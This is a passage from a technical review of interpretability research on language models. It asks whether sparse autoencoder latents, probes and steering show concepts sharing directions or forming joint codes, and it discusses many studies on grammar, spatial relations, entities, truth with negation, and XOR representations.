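The number of active latents also affects which latents occur together. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data containing circles, spheres and other known shapes. With few latents active, the autoencoders split each shape among separate latents. With more, a small group of latents was active together across the whole shape, and with more still, redundant latents joined in. By their account, splitting a shape produces mainly negative couplings, while covering it with a small group produces mainly positive ones. Changing the number of active latents can therefore reverse the sign of the co-occurrence even if the activations stay the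 same.

The counts also depend on the autoencoder's training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders with 131,000 latents that differed only in their random starting values. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents were shared between runs. If each latent's chance of being shared were independent of its partner's, about 9 percent of pairs from one run would exist in another.

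Even a cluster with a clear theme is weak evidence that its latents match features of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest on real activations. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The paper also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose features varied in frequency. Three designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining 71 percent of the variance, and the fourth found 43 percent.

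### Structure in the text and structure in the model

Even a perfect count of which concepts are active together would not show whether the model uses that relationship. One group of interpretability researchers argues that methods that examine activations one layer at a time find features of the activations, which need not be features of the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but none of its calculations depend on that relationship. The curve will still appear in its activations, where a researcher may find it. Text is full of such relationships, and a model of limited size can't use them all.

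Even when the model uses a pattern that an autoencoder finds, it may divide the pattern up differently. An autoencoder might describe a curve with 500 latents while later layers read it through 100 directions, with fine detail only where they need it. Some directions may also be by-products. If ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them, the model does not use the other nine dimensions of their activity, and the activations alone do not show which dimension it does use.

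Some evidence suggests that text alone can produce this kind of structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents that score about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Running the co-occurrence counts on an untrained model would show how much of the clustering arises without any learning by the model.

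Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a more specific explanation for why models arrange concepts hierarchically. In WordNet, a database that links "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", words with fewer steps between them occur together more often in text. In their fitted curve, the co-occurrence score falls by about 70 percent with each step. They proved that this decline alone makes simple word embeddings separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words had much the same layout. A hierarchical layout is therefore poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The model may still use the layout, since word statistics help predict words.

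Critics of the argument about activations replied that researchers can change a direction and see whether the output changes as expected. Proponents answered that a direction only close to one the model uses would often pass this test. Another critic saw little harm in having a latent for "red square" when the model treats red and square separately, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together reveal the effect of red. The proponents objected that the same defense would apply to single neurons, which describe an activation perfectly but explain little.

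Both sides agree that the argument is not conclusive. Activations contain everything the later layers use, and autoencoders find separate parts when this makes the description sparser. The two sides disagree about whether the sparsest description is the one the model uses, which can't be determined from a single layer's activations. The proponents recommend adding information from other layers, gradients or the weights.

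Interventions have at least shown that some groups of co-activating latents affect the output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B whose activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded latents active on more than 1 percent of tokens and kept the connected groups. Switching off the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China's language with "English". Such swaps worked 96 percent of the time for facts about countries, but only 48 percent for verb tasks such as forming the past tense.

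Typically, only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect, and co-activation alone did not identify which ones. The links also run between layers, so they may connect stages of a single concept and do not establish that two concepts share an activation.

### Detecting the four kinds of co-activation

Co-occurrence counts are most useful for detecting correlation. If two latents are active on the same token much more or less often than chance predicts, and similar latents show the same pattern in autoencoders with other widths and initializations, the underlying features are probably correlated. Failing to find such a pattern is weaker evidence that features are uncorrelated, because the autoencoder may have merged the two features or dropped one of them. The counts add no information about density beyond what the L0 provides.

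If one concept implies another, their overlap coefficient should be 1. But if the latent for "preposition" fails to activate on a tenth of the prepositions of place, the coefficient falls to 0.9 and the implication looks like a strong correlation. Autoencoders can also leave the broader latent inactive when a narrower one is active. Jaccard similarity and phi are symmetric, so they can't show which of two concepts implies the other.

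These counts can't show whether a model uses a joint code. If the latents for "cat" and "under" are both active, the count is the same with or without one. A latent that responds only to the combination isn't conclusive either, as the toy experiments showed. To find a joint code, researchers have to compare the activation for the combination with the sum of the activations for its parts.

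## Do grammar, spatial relations and entities share directions?

To probe a model, researchers pick a named concept, such as plural nouns or "above", and test whether they can detect it in the model's activations. When they count co-occurrences, they instead start with latents and look for their meanings afterwards. Linear probes can detect grammatical properties, spatial relations and facts about entities, sometimes in the same activation. It is much less clear whether these three kinds of concept share directions, because most direct measurements of overlap compare concepts of one kind, such as nouns with verbs.

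### Grammar

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability research on syntax, covers 147 studies that used probes. The probes detected part of speech and agreement (such as a plural subject taking a plural verb) most easily. In a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher for part of speech and 20 points higher for agreement than for argument structure (which participants a verb takes and in what roles). Negation was as hard to detect as argument structure. Whether a model predicts the next token or fills in blanks made no significant difference to accuracy.

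Part of speech and number belong to single words, so a probe can look for them in the activation at the word. A syntactic relation connects two words, and the usual method, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, measures a distance between two activations. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies it at every layer. The researchers average the activations of each word's tokens to get one vector h per word, then train a matrix B with 64 rows so that

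d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

matches the number of steps between words u and v in the sentence's syntax tree. In "The cat was sleeping under the table", a standard tree links "under" to "table", "table" to "sleeping" and "sleeping" to "cat". "Under" is therefore one step from "table" and three from "cat".

This kind of probe measures syntax in a subspace of up to 64 dimensions rather than along a single direction, and any concept that changes the activation within that subspace can change the measured distance. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction would have only about 1.6 percent of its squared length in a 64-dimensional subspace, so entities may have little effect on the measured syntax tree. Measuring that effect would require the entity directions from the same model and layer.

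Good probe accuracy is also weak evidence that a model uses the tree. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the accuracy of such probes across models with the models' scores on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with only one grammatical sentence. The two were clearly related only for agreement between words such as "herself" and the words they refer to. Probe accuracy did not predict the score even for subject-verb agreement. Some probes designed to ignore syntax did predict scores on individual tests.

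A single activation can contain both grammar and word identity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained three linear probes to identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from the last-layer activation at its full stop. All three were highly accurate, so the activation must contain information about each word's role as well as which words appeared.

### Spatial relations

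In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 objects and six relations. They recorded the activation of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token before the full stop ("table" in this example). A linear probe identified the relation with 1.00 accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 28, on pairs of objects the probe had not been trained on.

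So the activation at "table" contains a relation that an earlier word expressed. But each relation had the same wording in every sentence, so the probe might only have detected that the word "above" had appeared. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) makes this explanation less likely for spatial probes in general. Its linear probes were trained on layout descriptions with fixed wording but still scored well above chance on descriptions with varied wording, including ones in French, Spanish and Italian. Intervening along the probes' directions also changed the model's predictions, most strongly in the middle layers.

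Tehenan and colleagues then asked whether the six probe directions form a coordinate system, with "below" as the reverse of "above". The table gives the cosine similarity at layer 24 between each relation's direction and the reverse of the opposite relation's direction, with 1 meaning an exact match. It also shows how often steering along a relation's direction made the model name that relation.

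| Opposites | Cosine in all 3,072 dimensions | Cosine after projection | Steering successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above, below | 0.45 | 0.978 | 100 and 100 |
| left, right | 0.96 | 0.997 | 100 and 79 |
| in front of, behind | 0.11 | 0.995 | 62 and 5 |

The projection keeps only the first few principal components of the probe directions, and the researchers treat this low-dimensional picture as the model's map of space. I find the middle column less convincing than the first because the projection discards much of what doesn't fit the pattern. The same gap appears when they add the directions for "above" and "left". The sum has a cosine of 0.9999 with the direction for "above and left" after projection, but only 0.41 in the full space.

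The steering results also favour the first column, though not consistently. "In front of" and "behind" had the worst match in the full space and the lowest success rates, but "above" and "below" worked every time despite a cosine of only 0.45. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens. Token count can't be the whole explanation, since "to the left of" also has several tokens and never failed, and "behind" nearly always failed even though it is one word.

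In two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, the probe directions for vertical and horizontal relations had cosines of only 0.06 to 0.13 in the full space. This suggests that spatial relations on different axes have mostly separate directions, though the features themselves may overlap more than the probe directions do.

Other spatial information is harder to find in late layers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained linear probes for relative position, orientation and coordinates. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers and much less accurate in the last ones. They had to recover vectors and coordinates, which is harder than recognizing one of six stated relations.

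A model can also represent the right spatial relation internally and still give the wrong answer. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), seven models that accept images picked the wrong relation after the researchers added another spatial option to the question. A linear probe at the last token still identified the true relation in 99.8 percent of these failures. With a blank image, the probe's accuracy fell to 13.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four relations, so the question text alone does not explain the probe's accuracy.

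### Entities and their attributes

The name of a person or place often spans several tokens, and the model has not processed the whole name until the last one, so researchers usually look for entities there. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell which entity a mention referred to, including when names were ambiguous or an entity had several names. The classifiers reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.9 in early layers.

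*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found evidence that an entity's attributes can be read linearly from the activation at its name. The study covered five models and five categories of entity. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from that activation to the vector the model uses to score the first token of the correct answer. They found a linearly decodable signal in all five models and repeated the analysis on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Each map had a rank of 512, so it could use up to 512 dimensions of the activation. The maps therefore don't supply a single direction for "capital city" that could be compared with a direction for "noun".

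*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) fitted similar maps from one entity to a related one with only 50 training examples. Averaging or cleaning the activations before fitting the maps lost semantic information, so an entity's representation is not just what remains after removing the context of each mention.

One activation can also hold information about more than one entity. *Slot Machines* (2026) gave a model texts describing up to eight entities and trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of token and entity. Accuracy was high for the entity being described and above the general level for the previous one. It fell quickly for earlier entities, although the first one in the text remained detectable. A method that assigns each token's activation to a single entity would miss the others, and averaging such activations could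 include traits of the previous entity.

None of these studies looked for all three kinds of concept in the same activations. They use different models and take activations from different tokens: the word itself for part of speech, the end of a name for entities, and the end of a sentence for relations. Comparing their published directions would be meaningless even if the dimensions matched. The activation at "table" in "The cup is above the table" would suit a joint test, because it could contain "singular noun", the object "table" and the relation "above". Tehenan and colleagues probed it for spatial information but not for grammar.

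### Names and roles in the same activation

Some of the best evidence on how an entity and a relation combine comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026). In psychology, a cognitive map is an internal representation that animals may use to navigate. But the experiments cover relations in general, in 14 settings that include family trees, orderings such as age, and biological interactions. The researchers tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

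Each text stated two relationships, for example "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then had to answer questions such as who Carol's grandmother was. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could do this, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

To see what the activations contained, the researchers built "mosaics" from several texts. They recorded the activations at every layer for the text about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a text about Daisy, Eve and Fiona that had the same structure. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" and asked the model questions about the result.

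The model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the activation at "Eve" had stored "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The activation therefore carried a name and, separately, a role that was the same in both texts.

A second mosaic tested whether the two parts add up:

activation ≈ name part + role part

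The researchers placed one name in the first role in one text and in the last role in another. Subtracting one of the name's activations from the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. In a text not used to calculate this difference, they added it to the activations at "Alice" and subtracted it from those at "Carol". The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. This worked in most of the settings and models.

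Because the same role difference works for new names, a steering method could use it without information about who is in the role. The experiment does not show that name and role directions are at right angles, since two vectors can add up exactly to an activation and still overlap. It also replaced the activations at all layers together, so it doesn't show at which layer the two parts are easiest to separate.

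A test on attention gives rough evidence that the model first uses a name to find a role, then uses a role to find a name. Attention uses "keys" to decide which earlier tokens to read and "values" as the content it retrieves. The model still answered correctly when information about names remained only in the keys of the first half of its layers and the values of the second half (for Qwen models, the split was at two thirds). It failed with the reverse arrangement.

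Qin and colleagues also tested whether the model gives each person a position in the whole structure, like a point on a map. They took the activations for the second relationship, up to and including "Carol", from a text that began "Alice has mother Beth", and put them into the original text. If these activations had contained Carol's position relative to Alice, the answers should have followed the text they came from. With some exceptions, mainly for family trees, the answers followed the original text, so the model had stored the two links separately and combined them when it got the question.

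A spatial probe that decodes "above" after a single sentence therefore can't show whether the model stored coordinates for the cup and the table or only a link between them, because it would be equally accurate either way.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured overlap more directly by counting shared units in Gemma-2-2B. A unit here is either a neuron (one of the numbers in an activation) or a sparse autoencoder latent. For each of four parts of speech, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on all four lists by the number on at least one.

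The overlap was about 38 percent for the model's own neurons, about 18 percent for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000. An overlap of 38 percent means that all four lists shared between 36 and 57 of the 80 units in each, and 18 percent means they shared between 18 and 37. The exact number depends on how the remaining units are distributed among the lists.

These counts probably overstate how much parts of speech have in common. A unit that is strongly active on every word would be on all four lists without representing any part of speech, and sparse autoencoders do have latents that are active on most tokens. Two concepts can also use the same neurons and still have separate directions. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two neurons but are at right angles. Two concepts that activate the same latent, however, do share that latent's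 direction in the reconstruction.

A second measure avoids some of this by comparing how strongly a unit responds to each class. It is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the average over all units, for parts of speech and for seven types of named entity.

| Units | Average active per token | Parts of speech | Entity types |
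|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | – | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.621 |

Autoencoder latents separate both sets of classes better than neurons do. Some of the gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives a unit the full score of 1 if it responds to only one class. A latent that is active on just a few tokens could easily meet that condition by chance.

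Grammar and entities differed most clearly when the researchers tried to remove one class and measured how much further accuracy fell for that class than for the others. When they set the target class's most active latents to zero, this gap was 0 for parts of speech in all four autoencoders they tested, but 17 to 38 percentage points for entity types. The latents most active on nouns, for example, were evidently no more important for nouns than for the other parts of speech.

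A gentler method worked better. It reduced each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target class. With this method, the difference was 22 to 38 points for parts of speech and 38 to 53 for entity types. In the model's own neurons, it was 22 points for parts of speech and 8 for entity types. So entity types seem to have more latents of their own than parts of speech do, and switching off a whole latent to remove one grammatical concept is likely to damage others.

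Fereidouni and colleagues made these comparisons within each dataset. They did not count how many of the latents for nouns also respond to people or places, which we would need to know to judge the overlap between grammar and entities.

### Countries, relations and verbs in Gemma-2-2B

Deng and colleagues, who replaced a group of latents for China with one for Nigeria, come closer to comparing kinds of concept. They tested three tasks: naming the capital, currency and language of ten countries; translating 11 English words into three languages; and applying five operations, such as forming the past tense or giving the first letter, to eight verbs. In each task they swapped the concept (the country or word), the relation (the fact or operation to apply), or both. The table shows the percentage of swaps after which the model gave the intended answer.

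| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

If the two swaps for countries succeeded independently, both would work about 89 percent of the time, close to the actual 90 percent. Countries and relations can therefore change together without disturbing each other much. For translation, the expected rate under independence is 74 percent, but the actual rate was ten points lower, which may mean that the two groups of latents interfere with each other.

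Some of the separation may arise because the groups lie in different layers. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, as did all the groups for words and verbs. The groups for country facts and target languages mostly lay in the last quarter to half of the network. Some activations still contained both kinds of group, because a few concept groups, including the one for China, extended through nearly all the layers.

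Using only the most influential latent for each country and relation, instead of a group, lowered the success rates on country facts to 83 percent for concepts, 83 percent for relations and 75 percent for both. A researcher who took one latent's direction as the direction for "China" would therefore miss part of what the model uses.

Tense was the least successful case. The researchers could replace one verb with another and still get a past tense 61 percent of the time, but strengthening the past-tense group never made the model produce a past tense when the prompt required something else. They suggest that a rule applying to every verb may not have its own module and may depend more on attention. Their method may also have removed the relevant latents, because it discarded frequently active ones. In preliminary tests, switching off these frequently active latents made the output incoherent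 in both grammar and meaning.

The researchers also checked whether removing the groups for one task damaged the others:

| Groups switched off | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Verbs | 73 | 64 | 63 |

The numbers are percentages of correct answers, excluding questions about the concept and relation that the researchers had switched off. Switching off the groups of latents for countries had almost no effect on answers about verbs, but switching off the groups for verbs did affect answers about countries. This might mean that grammatical operations and entities share latents, or only that the verb groups contained latents for answering questions in general. The researchers chose the groups partly by hand and, for translation and verbs, combined several into one, which makes it more likely that unrelated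 latents were included.

### Predicting errors from angles

If two concepts share directions, a model that needs both at once should make more mistakes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction on questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They recorded the last-token activation for each step alone ("author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell") and measured the angle between the two vectors. Their general score for a set S of vectors is

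CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where |S| is the number of vectors. For two vectors this is half the absolute value of their cosine. The score requires no access to the model's answer to the full question.

The researchers kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. Llama-3.2-3B still got 78.4 percent of the combined questions wrong. When the researchers ranked the questions by CI, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.873, compared with about 0.784 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ranking also beat chance for OLMo-7B (0.836 against 0.786) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.699 against 0.603).

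Activations for similar prompts form clusters, and the angle between two raw activations mostly reflects which clusters they belong to. The researchers therefore subtracted each cluster's average from its activations before making the prediction. Without this step, the score for Llama fell to 0.778, slightly worse than chance, and a high CI went with correct answers instead of errors. Comparing raw activations for a noun and a spatial relation would raise the same problem, because the type of sentence could determine most of the angle.

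A second test combined facts with languages. The researchers compared the activation for an English question with a set of directions derived from ordinary text in another language. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking of errors beat chance in all ten languages, by between 0.059 for Korean and 0.200 for Dutch. For two other models, it beat chance in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which may store some facts directly in Chinese rather than combining an English fact with a language.

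The effect is modest for single questions. CI correlated with correct answers at −0.21 on the two-step questions, so it accounts for about 4 percent of the variance. The researchers also did not change an angle to see whether the errors changed with it, so questions with similar activations might be harder for some other reason, such as the model confusing two related subjects.

They examined alternative explanations more closely in small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, CI correlated more strongly with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did. They also trained 75 networks on the same data with different random starting values. A network's own angles predicted its errors slightly better than the other networks' angles did, with an average rank of 42 out of 75, where higher is better and chance would give 38.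 The geometry therefore contains a little information about errors that the training data alone does not.

The most similar pairs did not always do worst. In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the trend did not fully hold in the tenth of questions with the highest CI. Lu and colleagues suggest that these pairs may benefit from constructive interference, which their score doesn't measure because it leaves out the sign of the cosine. In large models, they tested facts, question types and languages, so the experiment has yet to be done for a spatial relation and the grammar of the sentence that expresses it.

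## Do co-active concepts add up, or does the combination get its own code?

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all treat an activation with two concepts as the sum of two vectors. To test this for a particular pair, a researcher can average the activations of four groups of examples: those with neither concept, only the first, only the second, and both. If h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁ are the four averages, the interaction term is

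h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

If the first concept always adds v₁ and the second always adds v₂, these contributions cancel and the term is zero. If the activation also contains a joint code u₁₂ when both concepts are present, the term equals u₁₂.

### First names and surnames

Suppose the concepts are the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan". The table gives invented averages for activations with only three numbers.

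| Name | Plain sum | With a joint code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Michael, other surname | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Other first name, Jordan | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Michael Jordan | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 2) |
| Interaction term | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

A model that stores which sport each athlete plays needs something like the last column. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a linear probe for basketball should give both a high reading. If each reading were just the sum of a first-name contribution and a last-name contribution, the readings for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would have the same total as the readings for the two real players, so at least one of them would also be high.

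Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured how a pretrained language model turns a plain sum into a joint code. They isolated five MLP layers that take the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector and return the athlete's sport with 86 percent accuracy. Because the input is a sum, its interaction term is zero. On a scale from 0 percent (fully additive) to 100 percent (no additive structure), the MLP outputs mostly scored 60 to 70 percent. The activations, which also include the output of earlier layers, scored about 30 percent after the first of the five layers and 50 percent after the last. So two concepts can add up at one layer and have a joint code a few layers later.

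A joint code affects a difference of means even if the two concepts are uncorrelated. For features that are simply on or off, the estimate for the first concept becomes

δ₁ = v₁ + [P(2|1) − P(2|not 1)] v₂ + P(2|1) u₁₂

Balanced examples remove the middle term but not the last one. Suppose half the examples contain the second concept, and u₁₂ is as long as v₁ and perpendicular to it. The estimate is then 27 degrees from v₁, the right vector for examples without the second concept, and 18 degrees from v₁ + u₁₂, the right vector for examples with it.

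The interaction term can't be used as a test if one concept implies the other, because one of the four groups is empty and the term can't be computed. A third feature also confounds the test by contributing to the term if it is more common in the combination than expected from the other three groups.

### Truth and negation

One of the clearest joint codes in language models combines truth with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recorded activations at the end of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and of the same statements with "not". They approximated each activation as

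average + τt_G + τp t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The average is taken separately for each topic, and for affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_G always points from false to true. The vector t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and its direction is reversed for negated ones. Putting the four combinations into the interaction formula gives 4t_P.

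On topics left out of the fit, t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with or without "not". The direction t_P did equally well on affirmative statements but scored false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions, so it learns a mixture. If t_G and t_P were equally long and at right angles, the mixture t_G + t_P would score true and false negated statements the same. This explains why earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe isolate t_G. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

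t_P can fairly be described as an ordinary feature, namely whether the claim would be true without the "not", but this doesn't make the activations additive. Any two of truth, negation, and truth without the "not" determine the third. The model has a direction for each, so whichever two a researcher starts with, the third will appear as their interaction.

### The exclusive-or of unrelated concepts

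The exclusive-or (XOR) of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is present. For example, whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed is the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated". If activations are plain sums and the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for an exclusive-or can be at most 75 percent accurate, which it achieves by detecting whether at least one concept is present. To be fully accurate, it would have to give high readings for both single-concept groups and low readings for the other two, but in a plain sum the two pairs of readings have the same total. Accuracy well above 75 percent is evidence of an interaction term.

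The exclusive-or of truth and negation is obviously useful to a model. In 2024, an interpretability researcher tested combinations without an obvious use, expecting to find nothing. The researcher put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and applied linear probes to layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop. The probes detected the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, as they did for every other pair the researcher tried. This result depended on what the model had learned, because after the researcher shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75 percent.

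If models gave the exclusive-or of every pair of concepts its own direction, probes should fail far more often than they do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for concept a only on examples without concept b. On those examples, a and the exclusive-or of a and b always have the same value. If their directions are equally long and at right angles, the probe gives them equal weight. On examples with b, the exclusive-or is reversed and cancels the signal from a, so accuracy drops to 50 percent. This could happen with any concept b that stayed constant in the probe's training data, even one uncorrelated with a.

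In the same experiment, however, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse. The probe probably worked on "Bob:" statements because most exclusive-ors have shorter directions than the concepts they combine. If the direction for a is twice as long as the direction for the exclusive-or of a and b, the probe separates examples with and without a by 5 units when b is absent and by 3 when b is present, so it still classifies them correctly.

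In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, some readers who tried to replicate the result reported less success. One, using a different model, got more than 90 percent accuracy on each separate concept but at most 75 percent on their exclusive-or. Another reported that Pythia-70M exceeded 75 percent only in its last layer, at one point in training. The word "arbitrary" in the title therefore seems too strong.

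Readers also suggested that models may represent some exclusive-ors because they are useful, especially those involving "not", and others as by-products of computing many features with the same components. For example, an attention head that copies information about both concepts may copy less about each when both are present. A probe can detect the exclusive-or from even a slight difference of this kind, as long as it is systematic.

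In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network in which exclusive-ors arise as by-products. The network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Its task was to report for every pair of inputs whether both were on. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, for example 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. The neurons therefore form four groups for any pair of inputs, and because of the ReLU, these groups respond differently to the four on/off combinations of the two inputs.

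Different weighted sums of the groups give "both", the exclusive-or, or one input alone. In Newgas's example, the weights for the exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large as those for a single input, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights should favour the single input. The same values suggest that such a probe would transfer to cases where the other input is on. Ignoring noise, a difference of means for one input, computed over the four groups with the other input off, keeps 70 percent of its separation in those cases.

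Newgas found a similar pattern with random first-layer weights, which fits poorly with the LLaMA result, where shuffling the weights removed the exclusive-or. One reader of the 2024 experiment found that random networks contained exclusive-ors only if the input repeated each feature many times. This redundancy may explain the difference.

### How much of an activation do joint codes explain?

Even if many pairs of concepts have joint codes, these codes might make up only a small part of an activation. Claflin (2026) tried to measure that part in *Feature Integration Spaces*. The paper's motivating example is that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", so a model may need to represent how concepts combine as well as which ones are present. A sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents reconstructed activations from layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network,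 with one linear part and one part based on products of latents, then used the latents to predict what the autoencoder had missed.

The second network reduced the error by 23.4 percent, but the linear part accounted for 95.5 percent of the correction, so the products removed only about 1 percent of the original error. Training everything together increased the reduction to 41.3 percent, but the products still added little. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9 percent, the products alone by 8.6 percent, and both together by 51.9 percent.

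Claflin looked for interactions in the model's behaviour with a two-by-two design, using texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Another sparse autoencoder split the second network's internal activity into 7,500 "integration features". The feature that differed most between the four kinds of text had an F (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 26.7 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹). This difference is unlikely to be chance, even for the best of 7,500 features, but it could come from formality or emotion alone.

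Claflin then held this feature at values from −4 to 4 times its normal level and measured the model's scores for four sets of words, such as "therefore" (formal, neutral) and "totally" (informal, emotional). The effect of formality depended on emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). These figures imply that the interaction accounted for roughly 6 percent of the variation left after the separate effects of formality and emotion. A control feature and the linear part showed no interaction. The evidence is modest because it comes from one feature in one model. The later layers are also nonlinear, so they could turn a plain sum at layer 16 into an interaction in the output.

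In *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder's decoder adds a vector for each pair or triple of active latents, scaled by the product of their strengths. In GPT-2 small, a latent for "star" and one for "coffee" had a strong pair vector, and both were active at "Starbucks". The strength of a pair's vector barely correlated with how often the two latents occurred together (0.06), whereas the ordinary covariance between latents correlated with it at 0.82. This fits the view that a pair can be common without having a joint code.

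The products didn't improve reconstruction, though. For one type of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, the mean squared error was 0.55 with products and 0.52 without. If joint codes made up much of the activations, the products should have helped, unless the ordinary autoencoder already had latents for common combinations. Most pair vectors were also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini judged 70,000 pairs and rated 12 percent as clearly matching a combined concept. Koromilas and colleagues' steering test added the two latents' separate directions, so it did not test the pair vectors.

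*The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted a plain sum to three small models' representations of texts with attributes such as "negative" and "Mexican". The sum explained 31.7 percent of the variance for the smallest model, GPT-2, and 47.6 percent for the largest, LLaMA-3.2 1B. At least some of the remaining variance comes from other differences between texts with the same attributes. The paper concludes that none of it comes from interaction between attributes. The better evidence for this is that adding an explicit interaction term brought no reliable gain. The paper also argues that the attributes hardly depend on one another in the data, but that doesn't rule out interaction, because two concepts can be statistically independent and still have a joint code.

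*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) reports a preregistered test of a different property of latent pairs in Gemma 2 2B. For each of 390 activations, Richards took a plane spanned by the directions of two latents and moved around a tiny circle in it, tracking how the model's next layer stretched and turned the plane at each step. If the layer bends the plane, a pair of arrows carried around the circle comes back slightly rotated. Richards measured this twist per unit of area. He predicted more twist when both latents were active, but planes with two active latents had about 26 percent less than planes with one active and one inactive latent (a log contrast of −0.29, with a 95 percent interval from −0.44 to −0.15). The cause is unknown. The two kinds of plane also differed in how strongly the model was using their directions, and a measure of distortion in the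 carrying procedure explained about 40 percent of the variation in the difference. Twist describes how the next layer responds near an activation, so the result does not establish whether the activation contains a joint code.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

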